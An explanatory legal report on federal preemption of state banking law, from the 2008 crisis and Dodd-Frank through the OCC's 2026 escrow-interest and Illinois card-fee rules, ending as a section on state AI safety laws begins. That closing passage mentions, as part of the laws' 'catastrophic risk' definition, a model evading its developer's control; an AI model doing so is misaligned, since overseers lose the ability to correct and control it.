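Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to determine what had caused the crisis. In January 2011 six of its ten members concluded that the crisis had been avoidable, and blamed a long list of failures by lenders, investment banks, rating agencies and regulators. They criticized the Federal Reserve more than any other regulator, because it had failed to set sound standards for mortgages. They also faulted the OCC and the Office of Thrift Supervision for preempting states that were trying to restrain abuses, but preemption was far from the main cause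 they named. Of the four dissenters, three put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble, and the fourth blamed federal housing policy.

A rough calculation suggests that the direct effect of the 2004 rules was small. If national banks' share of defaulted subprime loans matched their 19.2 percent share of the market, they made 192 of every 1,000 such loans. In the sample used by Ding and colleagues, about 60 percent of loans were in states with effective laws, so preemption could have affected about 115 of the 192. If it raised defaults by 20 percent for every type of loan in this group, it caused about 19 of the 1,000 defaults. Even that figure is probably too high, because Ding and colleagues found an increase of that size for only one type of loan.

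The indirect effects could be larger. Competitors made riskier loans to keep up with national banks, and the extra lending pushed up house prices, which encouraged others to borrow more. When prices fell, the losses spread to homeowners who had never taken a subprime loan. Nobody has separated these effects well enough to say how many foreclosures they caused.

These studies also measure only what changed in 2004. They leave out the thrifts and the effects of the federal statutes of 1980 and 1982. White and colleagues point out that state usury laws made subprime mortgages impossible before 1980. The 1980 statute was therefore necessary for the subprime market, unlike the 2004 rules. But the market stayed small for well over a decade after Congress made it legal, and it grew large enough to endanger the economy only because of investors' demand for pooled mortgages, rising house prices and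 a passive Federal Reserve.

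## How the Dodd-Frank Act changed bank preemption in 2010

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21, 2010. In its report on the bill, a Senate committee had accused the OCC and the Office of Thrift Supervision of creating "an environment where abusive mortgage lending could flourish" (Wilmarth 2011, *The Dodd–Frank Act's Expansion of State Authority to Protect Consumers*). Congress based Title X of the act on the committee's view, although the research on preemption, most of it published later, supports a milder conclusion. Title X limited the OCC's power to displace state law and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to write and enforce federal rules on consumer finance, a job that seven federal agencies had shared. The preemption provisions took effect on July 21, 2011.

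### The federal floor and its enforcers

Section 1041, now codified as *Relation to State law*, made Title X a federal floor. A state law is consistent with the title if it gives consumers more protection. But the floor does not override the act's separate provisions on national banks. Suppose a Bureau rule gives borrowers five days to cancel a loan and a state gives them ten. An independent mortgage company in that state must allow ten days. A national bank must do so only if the state law is not preempted under the Barnett standard.

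The same section requires the Bureau to propose a consumer protection rule if a majority of states pass resolutions asking for one. The Bureau can still decide against adopting the rule, but it must publish its reasons and send them to the states that asked.

Section 1042 lets state attorneys general sue most lenders under Title X, which bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, or under the Bureau's regulations. Against a national bank or a federal thrift, they can enforce only the regulations. If a national bank offers an abusive product that no regulation addresses, an attorney general has to find a state law that still applies to the bank. Before suing under federal law, the attorney general must normally send the complaint to the Bureau, which may join the case, move it to federal court and appeal the result.

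Section 1043 kept the old preemption rules in force for contracts signed on or before the day the act became law, so the new rules did little for people who had borrowed from national banks during the boom.

### When federal law displaces a state law

Section 1044 covers how "state consumer financial laws" apply to national banks. 12 U.S.C. 25b defines these as laws that directly and specifically regulate a consumer's financial transaction or account. A cap on late fees fits this definition. General contract law falls outside it, and the act leaves that law's effect on banks to older court decisions.

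Federal law preempts a state consumer financial law only on one of three grounds:

- The law would discriminate against national banks in comparison with the state's own banks.
- Under the Barnett standard, it prevents or significantly interferes with a national bank's exercise of its powers.
- A federal statute other than the National Bank Act preempts it.

Most disputes concern the Barnett standard. The drafting on discrimination is odd, because the definition already excludes laws that discriminate against national banks.

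Section 1044 also provides that the National Bank Act "does not occupy the field in any area of State law". This made little formal difference for national banks, since the OCC had already declined in 2004 to claim field preemption.

The act's clearest change was to reverse *Watters*, the decision that had exempted national banks' mortgage subsidiaries from state licensing and inspection. Under sections 1044 and 1045, state law applies to a national bank's subsidiaries, affiliates and agents as it does to other companies, unless they have national charters themselves. If this had been the law in 2006, First Franklin would have had to obey state lending laws while National City owned it. A bank can avoid those laws by making the loans itself, but it then gives up the protection from liability that a separate company provides.

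Section 1046 ended field preemption for federal thrifts and put them under the same test as national banks. Congress also abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and transferred supervision of federal thrifts to the OCC. But thrifts would keep most of their exemption from state mortgage laws as long as the OCC kept its list of preempted laws, which was nearly the same as the thrift agency's.

Section 1047 wrote *Cuomo* into the statute. A state attorney general may sue a national bank to enforce any law that applies to it, but state officials still cannot examine the bank or subpoena its records on their own authority.

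| Lender | State consumer financial laws | Federal consumer law a state attorney general can enforce | Can state officials examine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mortgage company | Apply | Title X and the Bureau's regulations | Yes |
| Subsidiary of a national bank | Apply | Title X and the Bureau's regulations | Yes |
| National bank or federal thrift | Apply unless preempted | The Bureau's regulations only | No |

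### What the OCC must do to preempt a law

Suppose the OCC wanted to preempt a law like Georgia's, which required counseling before a high-cost mortgage. Under its 2004 rules, it needed only to observe that counseling was a condition on lending. Section 1044 requires much more work:

1. The Comptroller must make the decision personally and must consider the effect of that particular law on the banks it covers. The act calls this acting "case by case".
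2. If the OCC wants the decision to cover another state's counseling law, it must first ask the Bureau whether the two laws have equivalent terms. It has to take the Bureau's views into account but does not have to follow them.
3. The OCC must put substantial evidence on the record that the requirement fails the Barnett standard. That might include how long borrowers wait for a counselor, what the sessions cost and how many borrowers give up.
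4. If someone challenges the decision, a judge weighs it by how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is.
5. At least every five years, the OCC must ask for public comment on the decision, announce whether it will keep it, and report to Congress. It must also publish a list of its preemption determinations and update it every quarter.

"Substantial evidence" is a lower standard than it sounds, because courts usually ask only whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate. But the 2004 rules would have had trouble meeting even this standard, since they displaced whole categories of state law with few findings about any particular statute.

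The change in judicial review mattered more in 2010 than it does now. In *Smiley*, the late-fee case, the Supreme Court had accepted the OCC's definition of "interest" because it was reasonable. Section 1044 barred judges from deferring that way when the OCC preempts state law. In 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court ended that kind of deference to federal agencies generally.

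The OCC found a possible way around several of these steps. In a letter interpreting the statute, the OCC (2020) wrote that the case-by-case and evidence requirements apply only when it preempts a law under the Barnett standard, not when it relies on a federal statute other than the National Bank Act. Its example was the statute that authorizes national banks to make real estate loans, which is part of the Federal Reserve Act. On that reading, the OCC could preempt a state mortgage law without evidence on the record or consultation with the Bureau. The text gives this reading some support, because it attaches these steps to the Barnett standard. But Congress imposed the steps largely because of mortgages, so it would be perverse to let the OCC skip them when it preempts mortgage laws.

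### Interest rates

Congress let national banks keep exporting interest rates. Section 1044 preserves a national bank's right under section 85 to charge the rate allowed where it is located, "including with respect to the meaning of 'interest'". That language protected both *Marquette* and *Smiley*, so the right still covers late fees. Congress also barred the Bureau from setting a general usury limit, so no federal cap replaced state caps.

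The OCC concluded in its 2020 letter that none of the new procedures apply when it interprets section 85. If it redefined "interest" to include another kind of charge, it could free banks from other states' limits on that charge without following those procedures.

### The OCC's 2011 rule

The OCC revised its preemption rules on the day the act took effect, in *Office of Thrift Supervision Integration; Dodd-Frank Act Implementation* (2011). It repealed its rule on subsidiaries, accepted that attorneys general could sue national banks, and dropped its 2004 test, which had displaced any state law that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" a bank's powers. But it kept its lists of displaced state laws.

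The Treasury had objected to the proposal, although it rarely comments publicly on rules from the OCC, which is nominally one of its bureaus. George Madison, the Treasury's general counsel, wrote that the OCC "essentially reads the 'prevents or significantly interferes' language out of the statute", according to the trade newspaper American Banker. Forty-eight state and territorial attorneys general asked the OCC to scrap the proposal, according to Fox Business' *States say bank regulator still in their way*. Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase supported the proposal.

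The two sides disagreed about one sentence in section 1044. Under that sentence, federal law preempts a state law if, "in accordance with the legal standard for preemption" in *Barnett*, the state law "prevents or significantly interferes with" a bank's exercise of its powers. Madison and the attorneys general thought "prevents or significantly interferes with" was the test. The OCC replied that the legal standard in *Barnett* was ordinary conflict preemption, and that the Court had used the phrase only to describe its earlier cases. The OCC noted that another part of section 1044 refers to *Barnett* without the phrase, and that a heading in the thrift section mentions "Principles of Conflict Preemption". A federal appeals court had read the act as the OCC did in May 2011.

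The bill's history offers some support for both sides. The Senate had voted 80 to 18 for an amendment by Senator Tom Carper that cited *Barnett* but did not include the words "prevents or significantly interferes". House and Senate negotiators added those words, which is hard to explain if Congress wanted only to cite the case. But Carper said on the Senate floor that the negotiators had merely restated the standard "in a slightly different way", and Senator Christopher Dodd, who had led the Senate's negotiators, agreed. Carper and Senator Mark Warner later told the Treasury that the administration had wanted to eliminate preemption for national banks and that Congress had refused, according to Hamilton's *In Letter to Treasury* (2011).

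The OCC conceded that Congress might have meant to reject its 2004 wording, "obstruct, impair, or condition". It promised to reexamine any earlier decision that rested only on that phrase and then reported that it had found none, so deleting the phrase changed no earlier result.

The OCC's defense of the lists was weaker. It said it had reviewed each category again and concluded, from its experience as a supervisor and from banks' comments, that such laws significantly interfere with banking. It compared state disclosure requirements to New York's ban on the word "savings" in bank advertising, but requiring a bank to give customers more information is different from banning a word that describes an account. Two courts had found particular disclosure laws preempted, but the list displaces disclosure laws in general, including any that require only a short notice and might cost a bank very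 little.

The OCC answered that the case-by-case requirement applied only to decisions made after July 21, 2011, so it did not have to redo earlier ones. This was a reasonable legal argument, since Congress had not enacted a version passed by the House that, by the OCC's account, would have invalidated many earlier preemption decisions. But in practice, the OCC could keep its broad 2004 lists, as long as it did not add to them, without meeting the requirements Congress had just imposed.

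### How much the act narrowed preemption

Defenders of the OCC see the act as a return to *Barnett*. They say national banks had always been subject to that decision, and that Congress only confirmed it and added procedures for the future. Wilmarth argues that Congress substantially narrowed preemption and required the OCC to rescind or rewrite its lists by July 2011. He was not a neutral observer; American Banker's *Treasury Letter to OCC Stokes Furor* described him as a consultant to the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents state banking regulators.

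The disagreement comes partly from comparing the act's test with different earlier standards. The test was hardly new compared with *Barnett*, but it was much narrower than the OCC's 2004 rules, which had left out the word "significantly". Wilmarth has the better reading of the text, since Congress wrote "only if" and then specified how much interference was required. But little changed at first for national banks themselves, because the OCC left its lists in place and banks could continue to rely on them until a court disagreed. Their subsidiaries, however, had to start obeying state law.

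### The state supervisors' request in 2025

In July 2024 Acting Comptroller Michael Hsu said the OCC would review its 2020 letter. In *Cantero*, the Supreme Court had just told judges to assess how much each state law interferes with banking. CSBS welcomed the review. Its president, Milhorn, complained to Hsu that the OCC had not carried out the five-year reviews the act required and that the OCC's rules still displaced more than thirty categories of state law. The OCC had said in its letter that the reviews cover any conclusion that federal law preempts a state consumer financial law.

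In May 2025 Milhorn asked Hsu's successor, Rodney Hood, to rescind the rules, citing two of President Trump's executive orders. One directed agencies to repeal regulations that did not reflect the best reading of a statute, and the other targeted regulations that limit competition. CSBS's *Executive Orders 14219 and 14267* argued that the OCC's rules fit both descriptions, since they gave national banks an advantage over state banks and nonbank lenders. As evidence, it cited former Comptroller Hawke, who had called preemption an advantage of the national charter and said he was "not the least bit ashamed to promote it". It also quoted Justice Neil Gorsuch, who had asked at the argument in *Cantero* whether the OCC was "ever going to get around to" doing what Dodd-Frank directs.

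The American Bankers Association urged the OCC not to rescind its preemption regulations, as ABA Banking Journal's *ABA urges OCC not to rescind national bank preemption regulations* (2025) reported. On June 9, Hood wrote that the OCC "will not rescind its regulations" and that they were valid under Dodd-Frank and the Supreme Court's decisions, according to American Banker's *OCC denies state supervisors' request to restrict preemption*. He added that uniform rules had helped banks develop national products and markets. This is a reason to want preemption, but it does not answer the complaint that the OCC skipped the required procedure. Consumer Finance Monitor, which is written by lawyers, supported neither side's policy in its advice to clients. It told national banks not to rely exclusively on the OCC's regulations, because courts were now unlikely to defer to them.

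### The Bureau's part in the bargain

In 2011, the OCC defended preemption partly by pointing to the new Bureau. Critics had complained that federal consumer rules were too weak to replace the state laws the OCC had preempted. The OCC answered that the Bureau now had the power and the duty to write strong rules, and would also bring federal oversight to the nonbank lenders that had made most of the worst subprime loans. Dodd-Frank itself required all mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay, a requirement the Federal Reserve had failed to impose in time. With rules like that in force, a borrower loses less protection when federal law preempts her state's law.

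Supporters of state authority did not want to depend entirely on the Bureau. The National Consumer Law Center (2011) wrote that the Bureau "cannot do the work alone", and that states would find new abuses before those abuses became large enough to justify a national rule. Wilmarth wrote that state laws and lawsuits would protect consumers if the financial industry came to dominate the Bureau.

Between February and August 2025, the CFPB stopped work, closed examinations of companies, and terminated employees and enforcement cases, according to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Banking Dive's summary of the audit (2026) reported that the Bureau had dropped at least half of its enforcement actions. It had also tried to dismiss 88 percent of its staff, which employees challenged in court. A later plan would cut the remaining staff by more than half and eliminate 85 percent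 of supervision jobs, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Concocts New Plan to Disable CFPB*.

States can make up for some of this. The lawyers Kornfeld and Gehn told financial companies in *The GAO Report on the CFPB Reorganization* to expect more aggressive action by groups of states and more private lawsuits. A state has nearly all the powers it needs against a mortgage company or a payday lender. It can pass stricter laws, examine the company and sue it under Title X.

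A state can do much less about a national bank. Its attorney general can enforce the Bureau's existing regulations until the Bureau repeals them, but cannot write new ones or use Title X's general ban on abusive practices. The act made the Bureau the main examiner of large banks for compliance with federal consumer law, and state examiners cannot take over when it closes an examination. Under the OCC's lists, national banks may still ignore many state laws. A weak Bureau therefore leaves the largest gap in consumer protection at national banks, where the OCC had promised that federal rules would replace state ones.

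## Escrow interest and card fees: the Dodd-Frank rules in court, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, judges have argued about how much interference with a national bank's powers is "significant" under Dodd-Frank. Most of these cases concern the small amount of interest that a bank owes on a mortgage escrow account.

With an escrow account, a mortgage lender collects money for the borrower's property tax and home insurance with each monthly payment and pays those bills when they fall due. This spares the borrower large bills and protects the lender from the risk that the house burns down uninsured or that unpaid taxes become a lien that ranks ahead of the mortgage. The Bank Policy Institute (2026), a trade group for large banks, cites an OCC figure that about 80 percent of American home-purchase mortgages come with such an account.

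The bank can use the money in an escrow account until the bills fall due. In the 1970s many banks made borrowers deposit more than the bills required. Congress responded with the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act of 1974, which caps the deposits but does not require banks to pay interest on them. A New York law passed the same year requires banks to pay borrowers at least 2 percent interest a year and generally forbids them to charge a fee for the account.

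Suppose a homeowner owes $6,000 in property tax at the end of each year and deposits $500 in escrow at the start of each month. Her balance climbs from $500 in January to $6,000 in December and averages $3,250, so 2 percent interest comes to $65 a year. If the bank invests the money at 4 percent, it earns $130 and keeps half after paying her interest. If it earns only 0.5 percent, it takes in about $16 and loses $49 on the account. A bank with a million such accounts would owe $65 million a year in interest, regardless of what it earned on the deposits.

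Banks challenged New York's law almost immediately. A federal court rejected the challenge in 1975 and called the burden on banks "insignificant", according to the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* by the borrowers' lawyers in the current litigation (Gupta, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). The lawyers count fourteen states that have adopted laws on escrow interest.

### Lusnak and Cantero

In *Lusnak v. Bank of America* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that national banks must obey California's law requiring 2 percent interest on mortgage escrow accounts. It relied partly on Dodd-Frank, which requires lenders to open escrow accounts for certain mortgages and to pay interest on them "if prescribed by applicable State or Federal law". The court inferred that Congress thought large banks could pay such interest without much trouble.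 It also suggested that federal law would displace a state's rate only if the rate were "punitively high".

Banks dispute both points. Judge Nelson, dissenting in a later Ninth Circuit case, read the provision as a narrow exception for some mortgages, which would imply that banks are free of state interest rules on the rest. The Bank Policy Institute adds that the court never said what rate would be punitive, and that a punitive rate is more extreme than a significant interference. The second complaint is sound, because a rate could discourage a good deal of lending without being high enough to seem punitive.

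Alex Cantero and two other homeowners sued Bank of America for refusing to pay the 2 percent interest that New York requires on escrow accounts. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, at first ruled for the bank. It held that the size of the burden did not matter, only whether the state was trying to "control" a power that federal law had granted. Under that test, federal law would override a required rate of 0.01 percent as well as one of 10 percent.

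The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling in May 2024, because the control test would preempt nearly every state law aimed at banks. It did not decide whether federal law preempted New York's law. It told lower courts to compare the law with those in *Barnett* and six older cases, using the laws' text and structure, the precedents and "common sense".

*Fidelity Federal Savings and Loan v. de la Cuesta* (1982), one of the older cases, has become central to the dispute. It concerned due-on-sale clauses, which let a lender demand full repayment when the borrower sells the house. A federal regulation allowed federal savings and loans to enforce these clauses "at [their] option", and California restricted when they could do so. The Court held that federal law preempted California's restriction because the restriction took away flexibility that the regulation had given these lenders.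 States had also lost the cases on the word "savings" and on California's claim to dormant deposits. They had won the three cases on more general laws about taxes, property transfers and abandoned accounts.

A law requiring 2 percent interest does not closely resemble any of these. Unlike the laws that survived, it applies specifically to mortgage lenders. But it does not forbid an activity, as Florida's insurance ban did, or contradict a federal statute that mentions escrow interest. Unsurprisingly, the courts of appeals then disagreed.

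### Where the appeals courts part

| Appeals court | Case | State law | Result | What would show significant interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Circuit | *Conti v. Citizens Bank*, September 2025 | Rhode Island: the going rate on savings accounts | State law stands | A clash with a power or a freedom that federal law grants expressly, or a practical burden that the bank demonstrates |
| Ninth Circuit | *Kivett v. Flagstar Bank*, October 2025 | California: 2 percent | State law stands | A punitively high rate, under *Lusnak* |
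| Second Circuit | *Cantero v. Bank of America*, May 2026 | New York: 2 percent | Federal law preempts it | A limit on how a bank prices an account closely tied to its lending |

The Ninth Circuit held, by two votes to one, that *Lusnak* still bound it because that decision was "not clearly irreconcilable" with what the Supreme Court had since said. The majority conceded that the interest requirement raises banks' costs and may discourage some lending, but it found that the older cases left the question evenly balanced.

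The First and Second Circuits did compare the cases, but they disagreed about the meaning of Congress's silence on escrow interest. No federal statute expressly gives national banks the power to set that interest, but both courts treated the power as incidental to making real estate loans. The Second Circuit noted that Congress had regulated escrow accounts in detail without requiring interest on most of them, and concluded that Congress had left banks broad freedom to choose the rate. It therefore found New York's law similar to the laws in *Barnett* and *Fidelity*, which had limited similarly broad powers.

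The First Circuit thought those two cases were unhelpful because in both, federal law had expressly granted what the state took away. It pointed out that incidental powers are unwritten, so Congress cannot attach limits to them in advance. If a power were unlimited whenever Congress had not limited it, almost every state law that touches an incidental power would be preempted.

The courts also disagreed about how to judge the degree of interference. The Second Circuit reasoned that a state rule on the price of a bank's product necessarily has a material effect. It wrote that banks might offer fewer escrow accounts, recover the cost elsewhere or lend less, and it compared these effects with those of New York's old ban on the word "savings". Gupta and colleagues object that the court cited no evidence, although New York's escrow law had been in force for half a century. They add that Wells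 Fargo complies with such laws, as does Bank of America in other states. In *Conti*, by contrast, the First Circuit faulted the bank for not developing an argument about the law's practical effects.

Judge Myrna Pérez, dissenting in the Second Circuit, wrote that the majority's approach was "just a relabeling of the rejected control test". If federal law gives a bank "flexibility", any state rule reduces it, so the word "significantly" has no effect.

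Her criticism is persuasive, but the "savings" case is an awkward precedent for her side. The Court struck down a mild restriction on advertising, itself an incidental power, without analyzing the large trial record on the law's effects. To distinguish that case, the borrowers have to emphasize that Congress used the words "savings deposits" in the statute. A judge who takes the case at face value can reasonably think that dictating a price interferes more than banning a word. The Supreme Court's method requires courts to compare new cases with earlier ones that were decided by different standards, so courts were never likely to reach one answer.

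Under the appeals courts' rulings, Bank of America must pay 2 percent interest on escrow accounts in California but not in New York. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), whose authors advise banks, still recommended obeying state laws that do not directly conflict with an express federal power.

### The OCC's rules of May 2026

In August 2025, while these cases were in the courts, the Justice Department and the White House's National Economic Council asked the public to name state laws that harm the national economy, and bank trade groups named the escrow laws. That December the OCC proposed two rules to settle the matter. It published the final versions on May 19, 2026, two weeks after the Second Circuit's decision.

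The Escrow Powers Rule lets a national bank decide whether to pay interest on an escrow account, and how much. The OCC's *Preemption Determination* concludes that federal law preempts state laws requiring interest because they take away that choice. The OCC modeled the two rules on *Fidelity*, where a federal regulation granted an option and a state restricted it. The First Circuit had upheld Rhode Island's law because nothing in federal banking law expressly left the decision to banks, and the Escrow Powers Rule now does so.

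The determination covers the laws of Guam, the US Virgin Islands and twelve states: California, Connecticut, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island, Utah, Vermont and Wisconsin. The OCC left out Iowa, whose law no longer requires interest, and New Hampshire, whose law it understands to apply only to banks that the state charters. The result is the same for federal savings associations as for national banks.

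The OCC's analysis does not depend on what the laws cost banks. The agency wrote that neither it nor a bank has to show financial harm, because whether a law was preempted would then vary with a bank's size, its location and the state of the economy. In the $65 example, the same 2 percent leaves the bank a profit in one year and a loss in another, and a law preempted only when interest rates are low would be hard for anyone to follow. That is a reason to judge the burden over a long period or across typical banks, but it does not make the size of the burden irrelevant, since the Supreme Court had just told judges to assess the "degree" of interference.

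Among other objections under Dodd-Frank, opponents argued that the OCC had not examined the state laws one by one, as the phrase "case by case" seems to require. It had analyzed New York's law and then found the others equivalent, though they differ in scope and in how they set the rate. Oregon ties its rate to Treasury bills, and Connecticut uses an index of deposit rates. The OCC's position on this point is fairly strong, because the act requires it to consult the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before grouping equivalent laws, and it did so and the Bureau agreed. Whether a floating rate is equivalent to a fixed minimum depends on what one thinks is wrong with the laws, and the difference doesn't matter if the problem is that they remove the bank's choice.

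The objection about evidence is more serious. The act requires substantial evidence, but the OCC said that it had "not relied on any technical studies or data" and did not have to, because preemption is fundamentally a question of law. Milhorn, speaking for the state bank supervisors, objected that the OCC had offered no empirical data showing that paying a nominal rate, as banks have done for decades, significantly interferes with anything. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) also argued that the determination fails the Barnett standard and exceeds the OCC's authority.

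Congress imposed the evidence requirement on the OCC but not on courts, which the Supreme Court allows to decide such cases from legal texts and common sense. The requirement would add nothing if the OCC could satisfy it with legal reasoning alone. The OCC also made factual predictions that evidence can test, such as that the laws "may even increase mortgage pricing" and could reduce lending.

The OCC's paperwork suggests that the sums are modest. Under an executive order, a regulation is "significant" if, among other things, it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. (The term has a different meaning in *Barnett*.) The White House office that applies this test decided that the OCC's determination was not significant. But about 1.5 million accounts like the one in the example would be enough to reach $100 million, so the office either expected few borrowers to lose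 escrow interest or did not look closely.

### What happened when Iowa dropped its requirement

The OCC did have one relevant study to consider. In a working paper for the Bank Policy Institute, Laurence Bristow and Daniel Grodzicki compared mortgages in Iowa, which stopped requiring escrow interest in 2022, with those in other states. According to the institute's brief, applications in Iowa became more likely to end in a loan, mostly among lower-income borrowers, and lenders' upfront fees fell relative to those in the comparison states.

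The paper infers that banks had been recovering most of the interest through higher fees. The OCC reports that the estimate for lower-income borrowers exceeds 100 percent, which means they had been paying more in extra fees than they received in interest. If the estimate is right, the laws left some of the people they were meant to help worse off.

Because the study's comparison relies on one state, anything else that changed for Iowa's lenders after 2022 could have produced the same result. The study also comes from a group that was campaigning against these laws. Still, its design is reasonable, and opponents of the OCC's rule would need a similar study to show that borrowers are better off.

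The study's implications are less clear for preemption than for policy. A bank that recovers the interest through fees has lost little money, which suggests that the laws did not burden it much. But fewer approved applications would mean that the laws reduced lending, the power that federal law protects. The OCC mentioned the study in a footnote as a commenter's submission and did not base its conclusion on it. Under the case law the OCC cited, an agency must let the public comment on any technical study that forms the basis of its rule, so relying on this one might have required another round of comments.

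### The states' lawsuit and the Supreme Court

On August 11, 2026, ten states led by the attorneys general of Oregon and New York sued to overturn the OCC's rules (Finkelstein, 2026, *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption*). Oregon's announcement described the rule as letting big banks keep money that belongs to homeowners (Nguyen, 2026, *AG Rayfield Sues to Block Trump Administration's Lawless Handout to Big Banks*).

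The states filed in Portland, in the Ninth Circuit, where *Lusnak* is still the law. The OCC asked the court to dismiss or transfer the case. Law360's *States Rip OCC's 'Beltway-Centric' Bid To Move Escrow Suit* reported in October that the states opposed the transfer.

The central legal question in such a suit is whether the OCC had the power to write the Escrow Powers Rule. Congress gave national banks the authority to make real estate loans, subject to "restrictions and requirements" that the OCC may impose. A rule that frees banks from state law is not obviously a restriction or a requirement. The OCC answers that it has only clarified what banks could already do. The borrowers' lawyers argued in their *Reply Brief of Petitioners* (2026) that if the rule only restates existing law, a court can interpret that law for itself and owes the OCC no deference.

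The more modestly the OCC describes its rule, the less the rule adds to the banks' case. But if the OCC claims that the rule created a new federal freedom, it needs a statute that gave it the authority to do so. Judge Pérez noted that the Court in *Fidelity* found that the agency in that case had such authority before holding that its regulation preempted California's law. The OCC replies that its own authority is equally clear, and that an otherwise valid regulation does not become invalid because it displaces state law.

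The Supreme Court has so far declined to settle the question. In April 2026 it refused to hear the bank's appeal in *Conti*, and the losing sides in *Cantero* and *Kivett* then asked it to hear theirs. Bank of America, which had twice told the Court that the question was exceptionally important, now argued that it could wait, partly because of the OCC's new rules. The borrowers' lawyers answered that at least six states could still enforce their laws under the First and Ninth Circuits' rulings. Those states included New Hampshire, whose law, as the OCC reads it, never applied to national banks.

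On October 5 the justices invited the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, to give the administration's views in *Kivett*. Law360's *Justices Seek Trump Admin's Views In Escrow-Interest Fight* described the request as covering a set of cases. As of late November, the Supreme Court's docket for the case, *Flagstar Bank, N.A., Petitioner v. William Kivett, et al* (2026), showed no government brief and no decision on whether to hear it.

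### The Illinois card-fee law

The OCC used a similar method against an Illinois law on card payments and got results much faster. When a customer pays by card, the bank that issued the card collects an interchange fee, often called a swipe fee, out of what the merchant receives. The fee is usually a percentage of the whole payment, including sales tax and tip. The Illinois Interchange Fee Prohibition Act of 2024 bars banks from collecting it on the tax and tip.

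For example, a restaurant customer might pay $130 by card, including $10 in tax and a $20 tip. With a 2 percent fee, the card's issuer collects $2.60. Under the Illinois law, it could collect only $2.00, the fee on the $100 meal, and the restaurant would keep the other 60 cents. Merchants dislike paying a fee on money they pass on to the state or their staff. Banks object that the law limits what they can charge and that they would have to separate tax and tips from the rest of each purchase.

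Associations of bankers and credit unions sued Illinois over its limit on card fees, which a federal district court upheld on February 10, 2026. The court treated the question as "broadly legal and not factual in nature", a phrase the OCC later quoted to defend its escrow determination. The banks appealed to the Seventh Circuit, which planned to hear argument on May 13.

In April the OCC issued a rule and an order meant to shield national banks from the Illinois limits. The order was "interim final," a form that lets an agency act first and consider public comments afterward. The banks told the appeals court that the OCC's action was reason enough to strike down the state law, and the OCC supported them. Illinois's attorney general replied that the order was procedurally defective and did not change the merits.

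On May 8 the Seventh Circuit canceled the argument, vacated the February ruling and sent the case back without deciding either point. It wrote that the district court "should address these matters" first (Dautner, 2026, *Appeals court remands Illinois card fee case*). In June the district court permanently barred Illinois from enforcing the law against national banks. Illinois had gone from winning to losing in about four months, without any change by Congress or the Supreme Court.

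The June injunction did not cover federal credit unions, but the court extended it to them in September, according to Talamonti (2026) in *Illinois Quick Hits*. Illinois-chartered banks and credit unions cannot make the same claim because they have no federal charter. If the law takes effect against them alone, an Illinois-chartered bank will collect $2.00 on the restaurant bill while a national bank collects $2.60 on an identical one. Georgia's treatment of its own banks in 2003 suggests that a state legislature is unlikely to tolerate that difference for long.

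### Why a rule could matter so much when deference has shrunk

The OCC's success in Illinois seems odd at first because judges no longer have to defer to the agency on preemption. The court should have given the OCC's opinion of the Illinois law only as much weight as the agency's reasoning deserved.

A regulation that Congress authorized an agency to issue is itself federal law, and the Supreme Court held in *Fidelity* that regulations have "no less pre-emptive effect than federal statutes". In February the district court had to compare the Illinois law with the general powers of a national bank. After April, it also had to consider a federal rule and order aimed at that law. Because the OCC had changed the federal side of the comparison, the court could reach a different result without deferring to anyone's reading of *Barnett*.

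Less deference still affects an earlier step, where judges must now decide for themselves whether Congress gave the agency power to issue the rule. They may find that the OCC overreached, but until a court does so, the rule remains in force and banks can rely on it. The Seventh Circuit could send the case back without endorsing the OCC's action because the legal situation had changed since the ruling it was reviewing.

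Timing therefore favors the OCC, which can act in weeks, as it did in April, while its opponents may need a new lawsuit and years of appeals to undo its actions. The procedures in Dodd-Frank should slow the OCC down, but they may not apply to the Illinois law, because they cover state laws on consumers' financial transactions and interchange fees fall on merchants.

The same technique could reach well beyond escrow accounts and card fees. The Bank Policy Institute lists other recent state laws it regards as price controls, including New York's cap on interest for some buy-now-pay-later loans and Rhode Island's ban on charging people over 65 for paper statements. The OCC has said it will consider further determinations. In *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court*, Sanneh (2026) reported that critics see a revival of the approach that Congress curtailed after the financial crisis.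 The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because the OCC now names particular state laws, whereas in 2004 it displaced whole categories at once. But the new approach closely resembles the old one in that the OCC disregards how much a law actually costs a bank.

On November 12, 2026, merchant groups sued the OCC in federal court in Washington over its card-fee rules, calling its effort to preempt Illinois's swipe-fee law "slapdash" and beyond its authority (Law360, *Merchants Sue OCC Over Push To Preempt Ill. Swipe-Fee Law*). The plaintiffs included nine trade associations (Dabo, 2026, *US retailers sue banking regulators over credit card processing fee rules*) and also sued a second federal regulator (Olander, 2026, *Retailers sue federal regulators in latest drama over Illinois' credit card swipe fee law*).

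The dispute over the Illinois law itself was meanwhile returning to the appeals court, according to The Center Square's *Retail, Merchant Groups Sue to Undo Federal Block of Swipe Fee Ban*. Illinois has postponed the law twice, and it is now due to take effect on July 1, 2027. Federally chartered banks will keep collecting fees on taxes and tips unless the retailers or the state win before then.

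## The state AI safety laws that preemption would displace

While Illinois was defending its card-fee law in court, it became the third state to put safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first such law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), on September 29, 2025. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* followed that December. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026.

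All three laws address "catastrophic risk" and define it in the same words. It is the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

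### Covered developers and their duties

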